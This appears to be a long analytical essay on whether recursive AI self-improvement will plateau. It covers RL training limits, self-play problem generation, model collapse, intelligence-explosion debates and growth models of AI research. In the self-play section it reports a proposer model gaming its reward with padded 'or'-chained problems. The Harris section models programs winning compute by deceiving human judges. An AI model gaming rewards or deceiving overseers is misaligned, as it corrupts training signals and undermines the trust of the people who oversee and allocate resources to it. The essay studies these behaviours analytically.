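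Standard training struggles to go further because a problem the model never solves earns no reward, which leaves training with no success to reinforce. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal proof that common algorithms cannot make progress if the starting model cannot generate any correct answers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts this explanation but argues that a suitable curriculum (a planned progression of problems) can extend what a model is able to solve.

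The best evidence for new abilities comes from tasks that combine simpler skills. In Countdown puzzles, a player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) removed the solution pattern A/B + C, and all longer patterns built on it, from the training puzzles. The original model could write such expressions but hardly ever did so for the right puzzle, even with 512 times the sampling. After training on the other patterns, the model learned to use the missing ones, first the short pattern and then the longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar effect with chained maths problems. Compared with ordinary training, training on chains of two problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%.

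Other experiments suggest that the model must already have some ability to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen worked examples of two-part problems learned through reinforcement to solve problems with three to five parts, while models that had learned each part separately but seen no combined examples did not improve at all. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly found that models taught only one of two required operations scored zero both before and after reinforcement. However, a model that scores zero on a test can still have a slight ability. One model solved none of 150 test problems in 64 tries each, but according to its training logs it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems, so training had a few successes to reinforce.

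Training a model to choose correct steps more often can put new problems within reach. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million tries, so a pass@256 test would almost certainly count the problem as unsolvable. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will complete the solution about 12% of the time. For practical purposes this is a new ability, even though the model has learned no new kind of step. Yue and colleagues' results are still good evidence that the methods they tested, on models with up to 32 billion parameters, seldom produced such abilities.

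### Models that write their own problems

A model that has mastered its training problems needs harder ones, but not so hard that it never solves them. In Zhao, Wu and colleagues' *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model acts as both a proposer that writes small programming puzzles and a solver that tries to answer them. For example, the solver may have to predict a program's output. A Python interpreter then runs the program to find the true answer.

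The solver earns a reward for correct answers. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver never succeeds. A puzzle solved in two of eight tries earns the proposer 0.75. As the solver improves, the same puzzles earn the proposer less, which pushes it towards harder ones.

Average scores rose by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 percentage points for programming models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Although the puzzles involved only code, the two main 7-billion-parameter models also gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in maths. "Zero" means that this stage used no human-written problems, although the models had already learned from a great deal of human text.

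R-Zero, another system from 2025, does without the interpreter too. The model writes both questions and answers, and the training signal comes from how consistent its answers are. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), systems like this often collapse after early gains because their problems are less varied than they look. The proposer may avoid repetition within one batch but return to old problems in later ones, much like the cycling between Hillis-style hosts and parasites. It may also reword a problem without changing the reasoning it requires.

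Later systems bring in something from outside the loop. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the proposer a few human-written examples and trains the solver on problems of medium difficulty. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses an external search tool. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) found that filtering the proposed problems matters more than reward design, since removing the filter caused irreversible collapse under every reward tested. Some systems have not yet levelled off. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports that an image-reasoning model was still improving in its fifth round, though five rounds is a short run.

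The longest test is in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model for 200 rounds on 3,323 maths problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. For each unsolved problem, a second copy of the model, the proposer, wrote an easier related one, and a third copy, the Guide, scored the new problem for relevance and clarity.

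Without the Guide, the proposer learned to exploit its reward. More than 80% of its problems ended up with conclusions made of statements joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original problems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. These problems were hard enough to earn rewards but of little use for solving the original ones. When the proposer's weights stayed fixed, the solver soon learned to solve every problem the proposer wrote.

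Loss of entropy could also stop the loop. One training method made the solver nearly deterministic, so it solved each problem either every time or never. The proposer therefore received no reward and could not learn.

The full system reached an estimated final solve rate 7% higher than ordinary reinforcement learning. It solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary training never solved, though it made twice as many attempts. This is good evidence that self-written problems can take a model past an earlier plateau. The fitted curve levels off at about 67%, which indicates that progress was slowing, but its formula assumes a ceiling, so the fit can't be used to establish whether one exists. Bailey and colleagues also helped the system by reading the problems it generated during a long trial run and adjusting the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they saw. They expect that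 the hardest problems will require a Guide that learns too.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues more generally that self-play must plateau, because a closed loop in which the model supplies both questions and answers cannot add information. This is a serious obstacle to learning facts about the world, which a model cannot discover by reflection alone. It matters less in fields where rules already determine the answers. The rules of chess determine which moves are best, but finding those moves takes enormous computation. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, knowing only the rules. Where answers can be checked exactly, self-play can use computation to build skill without adding new facts.

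### When copies replace the original

Training a model on its own output without selection can make it steadily worse. In model collapse, each model is trained on text generated by the previous one, and rare words, facts and styles gradually disappear. Suppose a phrase appears in one in a thousand of a model's outputs, and each new model is trained only on a thousand outputs from the last. The phrase has a 37% chance of being missing from the first batch. If it is missing, the new model will never produce it, and neither will later models.

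Keeping the original data prevents this total loss. In 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared two policies mathematically, using linear regression as a simple stand-in for a language model. If each generation's data replace the last, the error caused by noise grows in proportion to the number of generations. If new data join the old, the nth generation adds only 1/n² as much error as the first. The total then stays below

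1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first generation's error, however many generations follow.

Old data keep the error from growing without limit, but they do not guarantee that it will fall. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that even a tiny share of synthetic text can stop a model from benefiting from a larger training set. To improve on the original data, the synthetic text must be better than a random sample of the model's output, which requires a selector that can recognise good answers. Model collapse is therefore a strong argument against training on unfiltered output, but a much weaker one against a loop in which Lean checks every proof.

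### The proofs of 2026

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow. Lenat's AM, by contrast, found nothing on its own that mathematicians didn't already know.

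These proofs rule out the simplest version of the sharpening account, in which a model can produce only what its original version would have produced in a few hundred tries. Suppose a model gets each line of a proof right 99.99% of the time. Its chance of getting 17 million lines right in a row is about 1 in 10⁷³⁸, so no feasible number of samples would contain the whole proof. But if Lean rejects each bad line immediately and the model tries again, the proof needs only about 1,700 extra attempts. Real proofs do not divide so neatly into lines, but the example shows how far a reliable model can get with an exact checker and a way to store finished work.

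A checker can't supply the idea behind a proof, because a long series of valid steps may lead nowhere. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search, starting in an easier setting, then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a key suggestion near the end. Even if that suggestion only recombined ideas from human mathematics, as a defender of the sharpening account could reply, recombination is not much of a limit if it is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

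The proof is weaker evidence about the training loop because it shows what one person and one model could achieve together, not whether each round of training on a model's own output brings smaller gains than the last. It may also be hard to learn from. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Future models could train on the Lean code, but people may struggle to extract the ideas they would need to choose the next problem.

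## Can a search that understands itself escape the plateau?

The argument by analogy depends on the assumption that an AI can't avoid niche exhaustion by redesigning its own search, because good redesigns run out too. People who expect an intelligence explosion reject this assumption. They think evolution stalls because it varies its candidates blindly, keeps the same basic procedure, and cannot accept a loss now for a gain later. Reflective search, in which a system models its own improvement procedure and changes it deliberately, would have none of these handicaps.

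### What a designer can do that evolution cannot

In Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008), two observers who have watched the universe since it began, but have never seen intelligence, argue about what the first humans with language might achieve. The Skeptic points out that evolution takes millions of years to climb through a search space, and that brains have built nothing to rival a cell in hundreds of millions of years. The Believer predicts that, a billion years from now, brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in a decade. The Skeptic finds this ridiculous, but the prediction turned out to be far too cautious.

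The Believer's explanation is abstraction. A brain that has tested a few candidates can often tell which untested ones are worth trying, so it can skip most of the search space. Suppose a lock has a 20-digit code. A blind search faces 10²⁰ possibilities. But if a locksmith has noticed that each digit on the same maker's other locks is 3 more than the one before it (with 9 followed by 2), ten tries are enough, one for each possible first digit.

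Abstraction works only if the search space contains patterns like this. One commenter on the dialogue objected that the space of all possible programs has no overall pattern to exploit. Another replied that programmers still manage well, because they work in the small part of that space that ordinary programming languages make easy to reach. The first commenter suggested that minds might lie outside that part, which would explain why nobody had built one. Language models have since weakened that suggestion, because people write them in ordinary programming languages.

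The dialogue is a warning against judging a new kind of search by the record of an old one, but it isn't evidence that AI will outpace people as people outpaced evolution. To assess that, we have to ask whether removing each handicap would end a plateau or only delay it.

Replacing blind variation with informed guesses only delays it, unless the guesses improve as fast as the problem gets harder.

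If a search has plateaued at a local optimum, accepting a temporary loss can end the plateau. An engineer can take a working engine apart because she expects the rebuilt one to be better. Blind searches have weaker ways to escape a local optimum, such as neutral drift or an archive that keeps inferior versions. A designer can plan for a much larger loss, but only if it can predict the result, and planning doesn't help if no better design exists.

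The power to change the search procedure is harder to assess. Yudkowsky notes that evolution worked in essentially the same way throughout mammalian history. Humans, too, gained agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the brain's basic algorithms. An AI might do all three. But EURISKO could rewrite its own rules and still stalled. The outcome depends on how much each change speeds up the search for the next one.

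### When improvements compound

In a toy model with invented numbers, each improvement is twice as hard to find as the last and multiplies the speed of the search by m. If the first takes a year, the second takes 2/m years, the third (2/m)² years, and so on.

| Value of m | Each step compared with the last | Time for ten improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect on the search) | twice as long | 1,023 years |
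| 1.5 | a third longer | 50 years |
| 2 | the same | 10 years |
| 3 | a third shorter | just under 3 years |

If m is 3, infinitely many improvements would take only 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … = 3 years. That is impossible, so something the model leaves out, such as a physical limit, would have to stop the process first. If m is 1.5, progress keeps slowing but has no ceiling, and after ten improvements the search is 58 times as fast as at the start.

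m could also fall as the search improves. Suppose the first five improvements each triple the speed and all later ones multiply it by 1.5. The time per step falls from a year to less than seven weeks, then rises again. By the time a step takes a year again, a little over five years have passed and the search is about 4,000 times as fast as it was at the start. This process slows down, but only after what most people would call an explosion.

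The delay before one gain can contribute to the next also matters. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron produced 1.0006 new ones on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that are released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to produce 1.0006 new ones each, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that rewrites its own software can use the gain at once, while one that needs a new chip factory must wait years.

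### Evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky expects large returns, mainly because of how human intelligence evolved. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it should have if each advance had needed ten times as much selection as the last. Evolution achieved this without foresight, so researchers who get smarter at improving themselves should do much better. Yudkowsky concedes that the comparison is greatly oversimplified.

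He also argues from brain size. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought sharply diminishing returns, more efficient brains should have shrunk, doing the same work for less energy. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. So better brain algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

The argument counts against a model in which every gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware. Yudkowsky acknowledges that it is weak evidence about how large the returns are. He adds that selection for larger brains seems to have been weak in recent evolution, since Neanderthals may have had bigger brains than modern humans. The argument also concerns a fixed outside process that improved brains up to the human level, so it leaves open whether a mind above that level can improve itself at the same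 rate.

Yudkowsky expects a self-improving mind either to get stuck without outside help, as he thought all AI systems of 2013 did, or to break through into rapid growth, with few cases in between. The toy model shows why, because progress is steady only when m stays close to 2. It accelerates at higher values and slows down at lower ones. But the model doesn't determine the value of m for a real system.

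### One clever mind or many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson debated these ideas with Yudkowsky in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson argued that progress comes from many separate innovations, most of them small. Any one mind or project contributes only a small part of the total, so he thought an AI would gain far more from the rest of the economy than from its own discoveries.

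Hanson expected growth to speed up, not plateau. He counted about four past jumps in the rate of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From these he estimated that another would come within about a century, after which the economy would double every week to month. He pictured an economy of software copies of human brains, in which anyone with enough computers could add skilled workers almost at once. So the two disagreed less about whether growth would speed up than about whether a single system could get far ahead of everyone else.

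Small innovations can compound just as large ones can. In the toy model, suppose each innovation makes the search 1% faster but makes the next only 0.5% harder to find. If the first takes a day, each later one takes less time than the one before, and the total time never exceeds 202 days, however many there are. Hanson's point therefore makes a sudden leap by one project less likely, but it does not imply that growth must slow.

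Yudkowsky replied that adding more minds of the same quality is the least useful investment. No number of chimpanzees can match a human's intellectual output, so better-designed minds should matter more than extra copies. He also objected to extending past trends, because economists measured them when people were doing the research, and there is little reason to expect them to hold once AIs do it. Forecasters also choose different precedents. Hanson chose economic transitions, the futurist Ray Kurzweil the growth of computing power, and someone else failed prophecies of a new world.

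Hanson distrusted reasoning of this kind because new theories are easy to invent. He wanted them tested first on familiar problems, where data are available. Hanson and Yudkowsky had each identified a real weakness in the other's method. Hanson had measured trends but had no reason to expect them to continue after the change, while Yudkowsky had a mechanism but, as he admitted, too little data to estimate its strength.

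### Limits in the surroundings and in the problem

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence cannot grow rapidly on its own, because it is always adapted to a particular body, environment and culture. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Much of what lets people solve hard problems lies outside their brains, in language, books and tools. On this view, surroundings soon limit what a better brain can do. Chollet added that science already improves its own tools but seems to advance at a steady pace, even though the resources devoted to it grow exponentially.

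Brains are less tightly adapted to their surroundings than this suggests. As Yudkowsky points out, people write programs with brains that evolved for making bows and arrows, and play chess with visual systems that evolved for spotting tigers. An intelligent system can also change its surroundings by building instruments or running experiments. Chollet's argument is stronger as a claim about speed, because an AI that needs results from the physical world must wait for them, however fast it thinks.

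In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. He cites falling research productivity in several fields and argues that it falls because the remaining problems are harder, so replacing human researchers with AIs would not remove the cause. He accepts that AI may still get somewhat beyond its current level, but he disputes the claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

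His conclusion doesn't follow just from problems getting harder. The toy model already makes each improvement twice as hard as the last, yet progress still accelerates if m is above 2, because the search then improves faster than the difficulty grows.

Thorstad's best response is that nobody has shown why this should continue for so many rounds. To support the proportionality thesis, Chalmers compares Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who would design nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but unable to design a computer. And fast growth often ends. For example, a 1960 model of world population, extended forwards, gave an infinite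 population by 2026.

He also objects that bottlenecks limit acceleration. If nine-tenths of a process can be made arbitrarily fast but the rest can't be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Adding a bottleneck changes the toy model's behaviour completely. Suppose m is 3 and a tenth of the work in each step never speeds up. The first six steps then take 1, 0.8, 0.8, 1.1, 1.8 and 3.3 years, and each later step takes almost twice as long as the one before. If the slow part instead takes a tenth of a year per step, however hard the step is, the search eventually triples its speed roughly every five weeks. The long-run speed of the search therefore depends heavily on whether the slow part grows with the difficulty of the problem.

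Yudkowsky would reply that a capable agent looks for ways around obstacles. A uranium pile cannot remove the control rods that slow its reaction, but an AI might find a method that avoids the slow step. If such a method exists, the AI has an advantage over a blind process.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) grants that systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine can improve parts of themselves, but argues that optimisation works within a space of possibilities that people have prescribed. He sees no score that could have led a system from Newton's physics to Einstein's. He compares the problem to creating life in a laboratory, where chemists can make many of the components but cannot get them to sustain one another.

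The history of life is a partial answer. Natural selection had no score for multicellular bodies either, yet it produced them, and they opened up a new search space. Klainerman also says that humans can notice when they are stuck inside a set of assumptions and find a way out, which is close to what defenders of reflective search expect of AI. He considers this ability distinctively human but does not show that a machine could never have it. His stronger point is that nobody has yet demonstrated self-improvement that keeps going without human direction.

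### Is evolution any guide at all?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, criticises the use of human evolution to predict a sudden leap in AI ability. He argues that humans leapt ahead for a reason peculiar to evolution. An animal learns throughout its life, but almost all of that learning is lost when it dies. If a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation, while evolution adjusts the genes once. When culture let people pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, knowledge began to accumulate about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change.

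AI developers have no comparable amount of wasted learning to recover, because they already put most of their computing power into training large models instead of running millions of tiny training runs and discarding the results. Pope concludes that if the cause of the human leap is absent from AI, forecasts of AI progress should not use evolution as evidence. His argument also weakens Yudkowsky's evidence, because some of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may come from a one-time gain in the ability to share knowledge.

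The same standard applies to forecasts of stagnation. If artificial worlds stall because their organisms can interact in only a few ways, that is no reason to expect an AI research programme to stall. But some causes of stalling also affect AI. In Hillis's grid of sorting networks, the tests stopped separating good candidates from better ones, and the same problem later halted searches by AI agents. In such cases the evidence from AI itself supports the forecast, and the biological analogy adds little.

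Pope still considers fast progress possible by other routes. AIs might contribute so much to AI research that each advance speeds up the next, or they might seek out the data they need to learn a new skill. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the human leap and to give people more opportunity to experiment and correct mistakes.

### Machines that contain their own description

The arguments so far depend on quantities that nobody has measured well, but some mathematical results apply to self-improving machines in general. The oldest concerns machines that build other machines. In the late 1940s, John von Neumann wondered how a machine could build one as complex as itself. A factory is usually more complicated than its products, but living things have sometimes had descendants more complex than themselves. Von Neumann suspected a critical level of "complication" below which each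 machine builds a simpler one and above which the process can become "explosive".

His solution, as Zhang and colleagues describe it in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, combines a constructor, a copier, a controller and a blueprint of all three:

1. The controller has the copier duplicate the blueprint.
2. The constructor follows one copy to build a new constructor, copier and controller from loose parts.
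3. The controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it.

The machine both follows the blueprint and copies it, so the blueprint doesn't have to contain a picture of itself, which would have to contain another picture, and so on forever. If someone adds a device to the machine and its description to the blueprint, every descendant inherits both. A random change to that description is also inherited, and may produce a more complex machine.

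Von Neumann's design shows that complexity can grow from parent to offspring, but it does not show that it will. Tierra's programs also copied themselves and passed on mutations, yet they eventually produced little that was new. Von Neumann also did not define complication precisely, so the threshold remains an informal idea.

### Proof before change

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine addresses the quality of each change. It starts with a program that works on its ordinary task and another that searches for proofs. It also has a set of axioms describing its hardware, its own code, what it knows of its environment, and the rewards it is meant to maximise. It rewrites itself only when it can prove that

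expected reward if it switches now > expected reward if it keeps searching

The right-hand side includes any better rewrite the machine might find later, so a change that looks attractive at first but blocks a much greater gain fails the test. Schmidhuber proved that, if the axioms are consistent and the goal can be stated formally, every change the machine makes is the best choice in this sense.

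The guarantee applies to each change the Gödel machine makes, but it doesn't ensure that the machine will make many changes or make them soon. If the machine never finds a suitable proof, it runs its original program forever, even if excellent changes exist, so it may be on a plateau from the start. And if its axioms describe the world wrongly, it could prove that a harmful change is an improvement.

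### An introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues propose a threshold like von Neumann's for self-improving AI. They argue that a system needs introspection, which they define as the ability to simulate its own operation, find faults in it and work out what a change would do.

Zhang and colleagues start from a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. It says that for any rule that a computer can always carry out and that turns one program into another, some program does exactly what its transformed version does. This means a program can reconstruct its own source code without reading it from outside. They use this result to define a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result, and writes a modified successor, which does the same.

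They prove several things about such programs, but the claims about language models have a different status:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The program can reach any source code through a finite series of self-modifications | Proved |
| A program that can make any chosen change to itself must contain a description of itself | Proved, for finite programs that receive no copy of their code from outside |
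| No general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement | Proved |
| With suitable components, the program is equivalent to a Gödel machine | Proved |
| Sustained recursive self-modification requires this kind of introspection | Conjectured |
| Current language models fall short of the threshold | A judgement from their design and from experiments |

The program can provably reach any source code because it counts through every possible string of symbols until it arrives at the required one, accepting every change along the way. To reach a particular string of 1,000 bits, it may have to pass through about 10³⁰¹ others. The theorem therefore shows that no code is permanently out of reach, but it doesn't rule out a plateau that lasts longer than the universe.

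Self-improvement is also compatible with the result about deciding improvements. That result rules out a procedure that always gives the right answer, but a test can still settle many particular cases. Human engineers have always made improvements without such a guarantee.

For language models, the proposed obstacles are mostly practical. A model cannot read its own weights while it runs, and they would be too long to process at once as text. Experiments conflict on whether models have any special access to themselves. In one, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model that had trained on examples of that behaviour. Another tested 21 models and found no sign that they had better access to their own judgements than a similar model would.

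An AI may not need such access. Agents that rewrite their own code already run and test modified copies of themselves, which achieves much of what self-simulation would. Zhang and colleagues would not count this as full self-improvement, because the system gets its code or part of its evaluation from outside. But their threshold is more about self-sufficiency than speed, since a system that depends on stored files and a data centre may still improve quickly.

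Evolution also limits how general the conjecture can be. Life has kept adapting for billions of years even though no genome simulates itself. Introspection may be necessary for a single program that plans all its own changes, but not for every process that keeps improving.

### A family tree of designs

Harris models a population of AIs that design their successors. In standard models of evolution, random mutations pull a population away from a narrow peak because most offspring are less fit, so the population can end up on a lower but broader peak. Harris's formula for the size of this effect implies that, if mutations can alter ten separate features of a candidate, a peak only as wide as a typical mutation supports long-run growth at less than 1% of the peak's height. A peak ten times as wide supports about 61%.

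For AIs, Harris replaces random mutation with a branching tree. Each program proposes successors with fixed probabilities that depend on its code, and no line of descent returns to an earlier program. A program's fitness is the share of computing power that people give to its descendants.

Deliberate design does not guarantee improvement in this model. A program may design a worse successor, which designs a worse one still, until fitness approaches zero. Long-run success depends on the growth of an entire line of descent, so a line can win despite a poor start. Suppose one line has a fitness of 2 in every generation, while another has a fitness of 1 in the first generation and 3 from then on. After three generations, the first line has grown 8-fold and the second 9-fold, and the second stays ahead from then on.

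Harris then adds a condition called η-locking. Every program must have at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy that has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges on the highest level that any reachable program attains or approaches. Locked copies preserve what earlier generations achieved, much as an archive does, and even a small share of them is enough. If locked copies start as 1% of a population and double each generation (a fitness of 2) while the rest grows 1.5-fold, they make up half the population after about 16 generations.

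That proves the search reaches a plateau. The population gets past every local optimum but ends up near a ceiling, which is the best that the programs' own proposals can lead to. A superb design that none of them would ever propose doesn't raise it. The ceiling may be far above human ability or barely above the starting point, and the theorem doesn't establish how long the population takes to get near it. If fitness has no upper limit, average fitness eventually passes any given level, but a large share of the population may still be useless at any time.

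The assumptions leave out much of how people and AIs develop software. Harris's programs cannot communicate, combine their code with code from another line, or change how they design successors in response to what the rest of the population is doing. In particular, a program cannot detect that the whole search has stalled and try something else. So the model covers directed design but only part of what reflective search might do.

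Fitness in the model can also differ from ability, because if people allocate computing power partly by their own impressions, a program can gain more of it by deceiving them. Harris shows that when ability and deception add to fitness separately and evolve independently, η-locking drives both to their highest reachable levels. He suggests that objective tests would remove the reward for deceiving human judges, though programs could still exploit flaws in the tests.

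## Is AI research running out of easy improvements?

The toy model of compounding improvements depended on an unknown number, m. Economists have tried to measure something close to it by treating AI development as one large search. Researchers and their AI assistants propose changes to how models learn, score them with experiments, and put the best ones into the next model. If this search is running out of easy improvements, each gain should take more research effort than the last.

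### A growth model for research

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published a simple model of diminishing returns to research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains how later work adapted it to AI.

Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same ability with half as much training computation, A doubles. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700. With L researchers, efficiency grows at the rate

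dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find as A rises.

If AI does all the research, L depends on A. When each AI researcher needs half as much computation, the same chips can run twice as many, so L is proportional to A. Putting this into the formula gives

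dA/dt = k A^(1+λ−β)

where k combines the constants, including the supply of chips. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, k A^(λ−β). It rises with A if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ at 0.6, this works out as follows:

| β | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
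| 0.5 | 0.93 times as long | 7.5 years |
| 0.6 | the same | 10 years |
| 0.75 | 1.11 times as long | 16.7 years |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. Progress speeds up in the first row because the number of AI researchers grows fast enough to compensate. Taken literally, that row gives infinitely many doublings in about 15 years, which is impossible, as it was in the toy model. In the last row, progress keeps slowing but has no ceiling.

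The AI researchers in this model become more numerous but never smarter, so *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the model as something like a lower bound on what might happen.

Papers use the letter r in two ways. Some use it for the ratio λ/β, the number of times efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 on either definition. In the first row of the table, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1. In the last row, the ratio is 0.8 and the exponent is 0.85.

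### Measuring the returns

Outside AI, there is fairly clear evidence that steady technological growth takes ever more research. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. So β is normally positive, and a fixed number of human researchers would make slower and slower progress. That doesn't settle the question for AI, where the number of researchers could grow with the technology.

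When efficiency grows at a steady rate, λ/β equals that growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both efficiency and effort triple every year, which gives a ratio of exactly 1, right on the threshold. Other published figures for efficiency give quite different answers. The last column below assumes that effort triples each year:

| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | Implied λ/β |
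|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models (2025) | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of the largest models (2025) | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining (2024) | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of training (2025) | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of training (2026) | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

Research effort is no easier to measure. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold. The laboratories don't publish what they spend on running AI systems that do research, but OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the returns are lower than the table suggests.

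In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded that returns are probably above the threshold, because AI software has improved faster than research effort has grown. They measured effort by the number of human researchers. Some of the improvement may have come from the researchers' growing supply of chips, in which case this method overstates the researchers' contribution.

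Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more pessimistic. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises their work as finding that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last and ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is compatible with Eth and Davidson's conclusion, because it shows that β is above zero, and acceleration requires only that β be below λ.

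### Is the loop strong enough?

The growth model assumes that AI already does all the research. To find out how strong the feedback is while people still do much of it, Cunningham and colleagues divide the loop into three links:

1. More research effort raises efficiency. They put this return at 1, so 1% more effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient.
2. Greater efficiency makes models more capable. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
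3. More capable models make research more productive. Each point would have to raise productivity by at least 15% for the loop to sustain an acceleration without growth in staff or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of their own productivity that the last figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Each gain in efficiency therefore leads to another about 0.6 times as large. In this model, the gains shrink toward zero unless a company adds staff or chips, but the loop multiplies the effect of those additions by about 2.5, the sum of the series 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + ….

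The 9% is a rough figure, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been increasing. They therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Naam (2026) is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but with their own figures it would need to be only about 1.7 times as strong. Since the model is the same, the disagreement must come from the inputs.

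According to Smith, Naam also argues from OpenAI's data that AI is automating only short pieces of the research process. Naam expects each increase in capability to speed up research by less than the one before, and says that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money. In September 2026, he saw no sign that progress was accelerating. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and he points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

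Some of these arguments depend on the scale used to measure progress. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the standard chess rating. But Elo is essentially a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses this example to show that progress can look like diminishing returns on one natural scale and increasing returns on another. The Epoch index has the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as the exponential of this index, so linear growth in the index is exponential growth in capability in their model.

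This objection weakens claims about diminishing returns and missing acceleration, but not Naam's main calculation. The loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its links. Stretching the capability scale makes one link stronger and the next weaker by the same factor, so the product doesn't change.

A calculation for a single company could also miss the part of the feedback loop that runs through other companies. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) defines a number R that plays the same role as Yudkowsky's k. R measures how much each gain helps later research relative to how much harder that research has become. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each gain at one also produces 0.4 of a gain at the other. R for the pair is then 1.1, so gains can compound across the industry even though neither laboratory could sustain them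 alone.

### The time round the loop

Growth depends on the delay before one gain can contribute to the next, as in Yudkowsky's example of the Chicago reactor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this delay the generation time and argues that most models wrongly ignore it.

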